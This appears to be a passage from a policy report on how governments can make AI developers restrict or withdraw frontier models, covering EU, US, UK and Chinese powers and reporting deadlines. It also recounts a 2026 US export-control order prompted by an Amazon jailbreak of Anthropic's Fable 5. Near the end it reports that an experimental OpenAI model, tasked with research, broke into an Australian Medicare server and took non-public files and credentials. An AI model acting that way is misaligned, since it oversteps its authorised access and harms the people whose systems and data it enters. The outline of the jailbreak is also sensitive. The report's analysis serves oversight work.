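The European Commission does not appear to have made a formal request under Article 93 of the AI Act so far. Its help page for the Act calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. The AI Office held these talks for a year before its powers began, so its staff should at least know whom to contact at each company.

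Staff in the unit that oversees the riskiest models may not be reachable at night. Christoph describes the unit as small, and the code's drafters wanted it to grow to 100 people. The implementing regulation is also designed for office hours. Its time limits start on the next working day, so a deadline the Commission sets on a Friday evening runs from Monday.

### Promises to withdraw in the code of practice

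The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not. Under the code, a company that no longer judges a model's risks acceptable will restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The company makes that judgment itself, as it does under the Seoul commitments.

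Each company has to give the AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would stop being so. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has to update the report and share the new version within five business days of approving it. An official could then cite the company's own report when asking for the model's withdrawal.

The code also requires each company's safety framework to describe whether outside actors, including governments, can influence decisions to keep a model on the market, and by what process. This is the closest European rules come to a standing arrangement for withdrawal requests. A company could satisfy this requirement by stating that governments have no such influence, and the code doesn't require a contact person or a response time.

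### Reporting deadlines

The reporting duties are more precise. The table lists the main deadlines for frontier developers, including those under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
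| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | Same | Same |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
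| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | Same |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Larger cybersecurity incidents | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure operators | Cyberspace regulators, or the sector's regulator and the police | Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law |

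The European reporting deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. If attackers used a model to shut down a port on Monday and investigators traced the attack to the model on Thursday, the developer would have until Saturday to file its first report. That report has to cover what happened, what the company has done and what it recommends that the authorities do. The analysis of the cause can follow, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

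The European code gives a company two days to report a disrupted power grid but ten to report a death, possibly because a disruption can spread while officials wait, whereas a death is often harder to trace to a model. California puts danger to life first and requires a report within 24 hours. However, the law doesn't name the authority that should receive the report, so the company has to choose the right one. An engineer in San Francisco who feared an attack on a hospital in Ohio might not know whom to call.

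A jailbreak on its own triggers almost none of these deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists California's critical incidents, which include a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. If a tester found a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer would probably not have to report it to the state until someone had used the nerve agent. The 24-hour rule also applies only to events that already count as critical incidents.

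The European code goes a little further. It defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss is a reason for the company to update the model's report to the AI Office, but it only has to do so within a "reasonable amount of time". Officials who want early warning of jailbreaks, as the Super Intelligence Force does, will need a new rule or the developers' voluntary cooperation.

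California's law could make a federal system easier to introduce. According to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least equivalent. If Emil Michael's office wrote strict enough guidance, a developer could meet both sets of requirements with one report. California can already share reports with the federal government, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security.

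None of the American reporting laws in the table lets officials withdraw a model. While drafting SB 53, legislators considered a provision on the ability to shut down a model in a critical incident, but a California Assembly analysis called it "a disclosure requirement only". The analysis contrasted it with SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models.

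SB 53 imposes an indirect duty by letting California fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. If a developer has promised in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions, the state can fine it for breaking that promise, although a $1 million fine is small for a company of that size. The law may also give developers' lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

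### General emergency powers in the United States

The Defense Production Act of 1950 might apply to a deployed AI model. It lets the President make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government could perhaps stretch the allocation power to limit who can buy access to a model, but the Act's main purpose is to obtain goods and services for the government, and most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

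Officials have so far used the Act on AI for purposes other than withdrawing a model. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic because it wanted fewer limits on the military's use of Claude.

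The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is better suited to imposing a restriction. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the President can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That could cover foreign customers of an American model, or a Chinese company's hosted model in the United States. The act would be hard to apply to an American developer serving American customers.

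The Act also bars the President from regulating the exchange of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. A developer would surely argue that a model's answers are informational materials, but the courts have not settled the question.

The government has had more success against a foreign software company. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used powers derived from the same Act to ban the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from selling to Americans. To give customers time to switch, it allowed new sales for another month and updates for about 100 days. This is the closest American precedent for forcing a software product off the market under emergency economic powers, but an emergency involving a jailbreak would require withdrawal within hours.

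### Britain and China

Britain has no statute on frontier models, so ministers would have to rely on general law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can prohibit particular activities, so they could in principle prohibit offering a model. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

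No government has ever used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and ministers would have to show that existing law was too slow or inadequate. The heaviest criminal penalty the regulations can carry is three months in prison, which would be hard to enforce because most frontier models run on servers abroad. The Online Safety Act 2023 gives the media regulator, Ofcom, a more practical tool, since it can ask a court to make internet providers and app stores cut off a service. But Parliament wrote that Act for search engines and sites where users share content, so it fits a general-purpose model poorly.

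Chinese officials have more direct control. Under the interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a company that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It also has to limit or end service to users who break the law. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. The national cyberspace regulator can have other agencies block access to foreign services that break the rules.

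These measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and registration before launch, so regulators already have a contact at the company and some knowledge of the model when an emergency starts. The grounds for suspension extend well beyond public safety and include content that the government considers politically harmful. A company is unlikely to persuade a court to overturn a suspension order.

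The four-hour reporting deadline comes from separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. It is far shorter than any of the European or American deadlines, but it applies to attacks, faults and other events that damage networks or data. Like CISA's playbook, the rules might not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. The deadline does not apply to suspension orders, and the generative AI measures set no time limit for regulators to issue one or for the company to comply.

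## The June 2026 order to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, US officials decided that Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had to go offline. No US law provided for withdrawing an AI model, so they used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic disabled both models within five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, and Fable 5's customers waited more than 18 days to get it back. Bloomberg News published the letter, but accounts of the hours before it conflict and come mostly from unnamed people on the two sides.

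### From the launch to Amazon's report

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had introduced the Mythos line in April through Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers do. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public. Its safeguards were meant to stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners.

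A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the launch several times beforehand and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* cites people close to the matter as saying that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days earlier. "Approved" may mean only that the testers raised no objection, since President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave no official the authority to clear a launch.

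Relations were already strained for other reasons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts some of them, drawing partly on reporting by The Washington Post. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said the government had asked Anthropic several weeks earlier to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. That request was much easier to meet than the one in June because it concerned a single customer that Anthropic could identify by name.

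The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls on Mythos before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to impose a measure that some of them already wanted.

Amazon researchers found the jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to the company's models through its own cloud service. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources.

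Other accounts differ on the timing. The Irish Times puts Jassy's conversation with officials on Friday, while Axios reports that Amazon called on Thursday night and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Both accounts could be true if Amazon spoke to officials more than once. It is also unclear who wanted the tests. In *A warning from Amazon*, Nolan (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

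### Friday 12 June

According to the government, officials tried for many hours to avoid issuing an order. After Jassy's warning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, held an emergency meeting, according to Digital Today's summary of a Politico report. They tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who took the call after about an hour and a quarter, and three more calls followed. The administration reportedly asked the company to take the models down itself within 24 hours before it imposed export controls. An official told Axios that colleagues had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the newest model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official as saying, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours."

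Anthropic's version starts later, with a call from the government at 1 p.m. Eastern time. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but didn't explain the threat. The company immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it, the source said, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. According to another account from Anthropic's side, officials had not previously described the model as a national security problem.

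The two accounts are partly compatible, since officials could have spent the morning pressing Anthropic about a jailbreak without calling it a national security threat or setting a deadline. But if the first request to withdraw the models came on Thursday night, the company had most of a day to decide, and if it came at 1 p.m., it had an hour and a half. Neither side appears to have published a record of the calls.

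The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m., and the government acted almost three hours later. Amodei and his colleagues spent part of the afternoon and evening arguing that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same thing. According to Politico, Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. Quartz (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump personally authorised the restriction and put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in charge of the matter.

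Anthropic said it received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter as requiring a licence, "until further notice", before the company gave either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The regulations don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, though some early reports said that only US citizens could keep access.

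The order left Anthropic free to serve Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it ended access to the withdrawn models for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that shutting out all users may also have served a political purpose. But the technical reason is strong. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a foreign employee might use the model through tools their company had built on it, without logging in to Anthropic.

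### The return of the models

Talks began the next day. Lutnick and Cairncross represented the government, and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, represented the company. Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Amodei later took a hands-off role to reduce friction, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

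Mythos 5 returned first. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give it to "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, it probably returned first because Commerce could check every customer's name, which it could not do for Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users.

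The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The order had barred them from both models for two weeks, so the company may have had to repair the safeguards without some of its engineers.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, some time before 8:31 p.m. Eastern time, when Miller (2026) reported it in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again around the world by 12:20 p.m. the next day, when Bove's article appeared.

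| Measure | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, counted from the reported phone call | 12 June, 1 p.m. | 12 June, about 10 p.m. | about 9 hours |
| Compliance, counted from the letter | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | 12 June, about 10 p.m. | about 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Approval for part of Mythos 5's users | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
| Restoration of Fable 5 | 12 June, about 10 p.m. | 1 July, by 12:20 p.m. | about 18½ days |

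Restoration took almost a hundred times as long as compliance, counting both from the letter. Switching the model back on took less than a day once Anthropic had permission. The rest of the time went on negotiating, examining Amazon's report and training a new safeguard. Security experts had told the Financial Times at the start that a fix would take weeks of research, so the demand to fix the jailbreak or remove the model within 90 minutes left removal as the only practical option.

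Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer than the table shows. Bove writes that both models were available again to their users on 1 July, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Mythos 5 was still limited to the approved US organisations. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including international ones.

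### The export-control authority

The Export Administration Regulations let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security send a company a confidential "is informed" letter stating that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The bureau doesn't have to publish the letter, hold a hearing or ask a court. Once the company receives the letter, exporting the item without a licence can bring civil and criminal penalties, as Lutnick pointed out to Anthropic. This made the order both quick and binding. A request under the EU's AI Act could take eight weeks to reach the same point.

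Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. The first is a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that such users will get the item, according to HEAL Security. Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military intelligence use he had in mind. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

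The order covered Anthropic's foreign users in the United States as well as those abroad, through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who showed a Canadian colleague the source code of a controlled program would be exporting it to Canada.

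The legal difficulty is whether answering a prompt counts as a release of technology. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's replies, never its weights or code. The Harvard essay points out that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and that it wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on huge numbers of its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay counters that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export under the regulations.

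The order carried other legal risks. The regulations exempt software that its maker has widely distributed, and Anthropic could have argued that this exemption covered Fable 5. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. The controls ended a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

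A Biden administration rule would have given Commerce a better legal tool by creating an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Even that category would have covered the weights but not necessarily the answers a hosted model gives.

The letter had strengths as an emergency power. Commerce could send it within a day, address it to one company, and later ease its restrictions for named customers. It suited a danger from foreign intelligence services reasonably well.

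Export control was a poor fit for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital's security team lost access. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, since allies needed the models for cyber defence. The letter also included no conditions for lifting the controls.

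### The argument over the jailbreak

The administration acted mainly because of the strength of the underlying model. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than a large one in a weaker model's, because it might expose more dangerous capabilities. Officials also heard from several companies within a day, which must have made the warning more convincing.

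Their second complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

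The third reason is much less certain. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the government suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Nolan later summarized that report as saying the group used Amazon's jailbreak, which is a different claim. No public evidence supports either claim, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. If officials had such evidence, withholding it left Anthropic to judge the danger from the jailbreak alone.

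Anthropic objected first to the evidence. On the evening of the order, it wrote that the letter contained no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order and found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

Its later tests supported this. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

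Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. The tests show that the flaws Amazon found were easy to find, but officials were worried about what the same method would have produced on software whose flaws only Mythos could find, which the tests don't show. Anthropic replies that the method reached only into its "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also concludes that by all accounts the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge. On the published evidence, Anthropic seems to have been right about this jailbreak.

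The company also objected more broadly that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so nobody could release a frontier model if one narrow bypass justified a recall. Some press accounts said that officials were demanding safeguards that no one could get around, which most experts think impossible, but a US official told the Financial Times that a patch might be enough. The government eventually accepted a patch. Anthropic trained a classifier, a small automated filter that checks requests and answers, to recognise the method in Amazon's report. It blocks the method in over 99 percent of cases (CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9 percent), but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

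Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models.

Some people suspected a political motive because the Defense Department had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by writing that each passing day proved his department right to have thrown the company out. Yet US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

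### Allies, customers and policy experts

Politicians in allied countries focused on their countries' dependence on American companies and mostly ignored the jailbreak. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on American providers. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens.

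A government that has lost a model overnight, without an explanation, may suspect that the next American withdrawal request has a commercial or political purpose. It may also hesitate to share its own findings about American models if they could lead to another cutoff.

Customers complained that the order hurt their security work. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross on the Sunday after it was issued, asking them to lift it. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that the order gave companies less time to strengthen their systems before attackers learned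 to use frontier AI fully.

Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised customers to plan for the sudden loss of a model and, where possible, to build systems that can switch between several (Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for older settings and automatic routing that might still send requests to a suspended model. Such preparation would make a future withdrawal less harmful, and so perhaps easier for a government to request.

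Policy experts criticised the method more than the idea of intervening. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it came from hostility to Anthropic or from extreme caution. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said it showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed that Anthropic's own warnings had encouraged far-reaching controls, but still considered the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI, according to Just Security. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering".

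The most serious criticism for emergency cooperation came from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, who warned that developers might tell the government less about their models in future. An anonymous legal expert made a similar point, asking Bloomberg Government why a developer would volunteer for testing if the results could lead to such an order. The warning behind this order came from Amazon, not from a government test, so the order doesn't show that sharing a model with CAISI is risky, though taking part in testing didn't protect Anthropic either.

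### Standing arrangements during the order

The government had a standing relationship with Anthropic through CAISI, but CAISI seems to have played no part in the decision. Nothing published shows that it examined Amazon's jailbreak before Lutnick sent his letter. Amazon instead warned the White House and the Treasury, and Commerce wrote the order. A tester who already knew Fable 5 could have tried the jailbreak on a few older models that Friday morning and told officials how they compared.

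CAISI contributed to the solution. According to Anthropic, its researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published the results. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the government's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, even though their weakness was the reason for the order.

Officials gave no written evidence before the withdrawal. Amazon had already sent Anthropic a report of the finding, but the company had to guess that this was what concerned the government. Without knowing what officials believed, Anthropic could not show that they had misread the report or overestimated the danger.

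No one outside the dispute reviewed the controls either. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Commerce, which had imposed the controls, would have decided the application. Lutnick set no end date for the controls. Commerce lifted them after its own talks with the company, and the only known court case came from another firm.

Reaching people was less of a problem, because the two sides knew each other well and nobody had to verify that a caller spoke for the White House. It still took officials 75 minutes to get Amodei on the phone, nearly as long as the deadline they later gave him. A duty officer with authority to restrict the model could have answered at once. Anthropic might also have been able to take a more limited step, such as suspending Fable 5's help with security work while both sides read the report. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone proposed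 this.

### What Anthropic promised

No signed agreement appears to be public. Anthropic listed its commitments in a post on 30 June, and Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is hard to square with the government's position four weeks earlier, when it disclaimed any licensing of new models. By the time Lutnick posted, the government had also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

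Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards. Its engineers will work beside the testers. It will also set aside computing power and staff for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic's important promise for emergencies is to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so officials can test them, and take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. It gave no deadline for notification and did not name the counterparts. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy told the government, so a same-day notification from Anthropic might have changed the course of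 that week.

Anthropic is also creating a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and has opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws. If a jailbreak falls into the most severe class, for example because attackers are using it to devastate power grids or banks, the company will begin temporary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Anthropic itself decides when the severity is confirmed, and the measures need not include withdrawing a model. The company did not promise that the team would take urgent calls from officials.

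Anthropic is drafting the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it is meant to prevent another dispute like the one in June. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored low on the first of the four measures, the capability a jailbreak unlocks beyond existing tools. But officials disputed that point, so someone both sides trusted would have had to do the scoring quickly.

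The government made no comparable public promises. It has not committed to putting its evidence in writing, consulting CAISI before issuing an order, or reviewing an order within a fixed time. It also kept the power to send another "is informed" letter, which Anthropic's investors will have to consider as the company prepares to go public.

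## Other government requests and company notifications in 2026

Two weeks after the June order, the US government asked OpenAI to limit a model it had not yet released to the public. Most of the other known messages in 2026 went from developers to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic told officials, in some cases months after the event, that their models had entered or misused outside computer systems during tests.

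### The request to limit GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 consists of three models, of which Sol is the strongest. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reports that the request to limit them came from the White House offices of Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. Officials had discussed the release with OpenAI for weeks, and the company had given them a plan to open the models to customers in stages. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and advised against even a staged launch until other agencies had signed off.

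OpenAI complied, announcing the models on 26 June but letting only a small group of early testers use them. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". On the same day, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, so officials were briefly deciding who could use both companies' newest models.

Officials cited no statute and seem to have worried about the model's general ability rather than a particular fault. In a CNN report reposted by Hiru News, a source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. According to the report, OpenAI accepted the limits as a path towards a public launch.

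OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and overseas partners, among others. It also asked for a repeatable process for future releases, in effect a standing arrangement.

It is unclear how voluntary this was. When Lutnick called, OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models within hours of a letter from him. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* also points out an advantage for OpenAI, since people would find it harder to blame the company alone if a model released with the government's involvement caused harm. OpenAI has not published the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it could have added a customer without permission.

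OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. The delay disrupted customers much less than in Fable 5's case, because nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6 and no service stopped working. The episode shows that a developer will accept a delay at the government's request, but it is weaker evidence that a developer would accept a request affecting a model that hospitals or banks already use.

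The request also left companies unsure who was in charge. The White House had asked OpenAI to hold back, while the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic. Lutnick had intervened in both cases. A company that had agreed on a plan with Kratsios's office could still get a call from a cabinet secretary who wanted something stricter.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an experimental OpenAI model broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the model internally, without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server behind the Medicare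 statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

The best account of what followed is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after the attack on Hugging Face prompted a review of billions of earlier test and training runs. The company took another 29 days to tell Australia. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the break-in by then.

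OpenAI emailed its notice at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an address where the public can report security problems. Gallagher later said that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Someone read the message at 2:12 p.m. the next day, a Friday. After the weekend, the agency's security team began checking whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, learned of the incident at 5:26 p.m. that day. Services Australia took the portal offline at 6 p.m., more than five and a half days after the email arrived.

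Press reports usually give the delay as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. Those dates mix two time zones, because the break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. But nobody at Services Australia read the email until 11 September, so the government did learn of the break-in 84 days after it happened.

The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon someone in Gallagher's office texted the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, to ask whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had focused on verifying and containing the problem. The reply suggested advising the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

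OpenAI's first notice was also probably wrong on one point. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, and a ministerial briefing on 18 September repeated this. At the end of the month, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Reporting quickly makes such mistakes more likely, but OpenAI had already spent four weeks on this report. A short notice in August, with corrections later, would have served Australia better.

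Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company's response was "not good enough" and that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Asked why OpenAI had used the public inbox, he said that staff had seen the matter as technical and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

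That choice followed the usual practice for reporting a security flaw in a website, which is to write to the address the site provides for that purpose. This works for an ordinary software flaw, which the site's engineers can fix. But in this case an AI model had also used the flaw without being instructed to, and the engineers had no particular reason to pass that on to the people responsible for AI policy. Australia's April memorandum with Anthropic names no emergency contact, so even a company with a signed agreement could have ended up using the same inbox.

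### Hugging Face, visa forms and a murder tip

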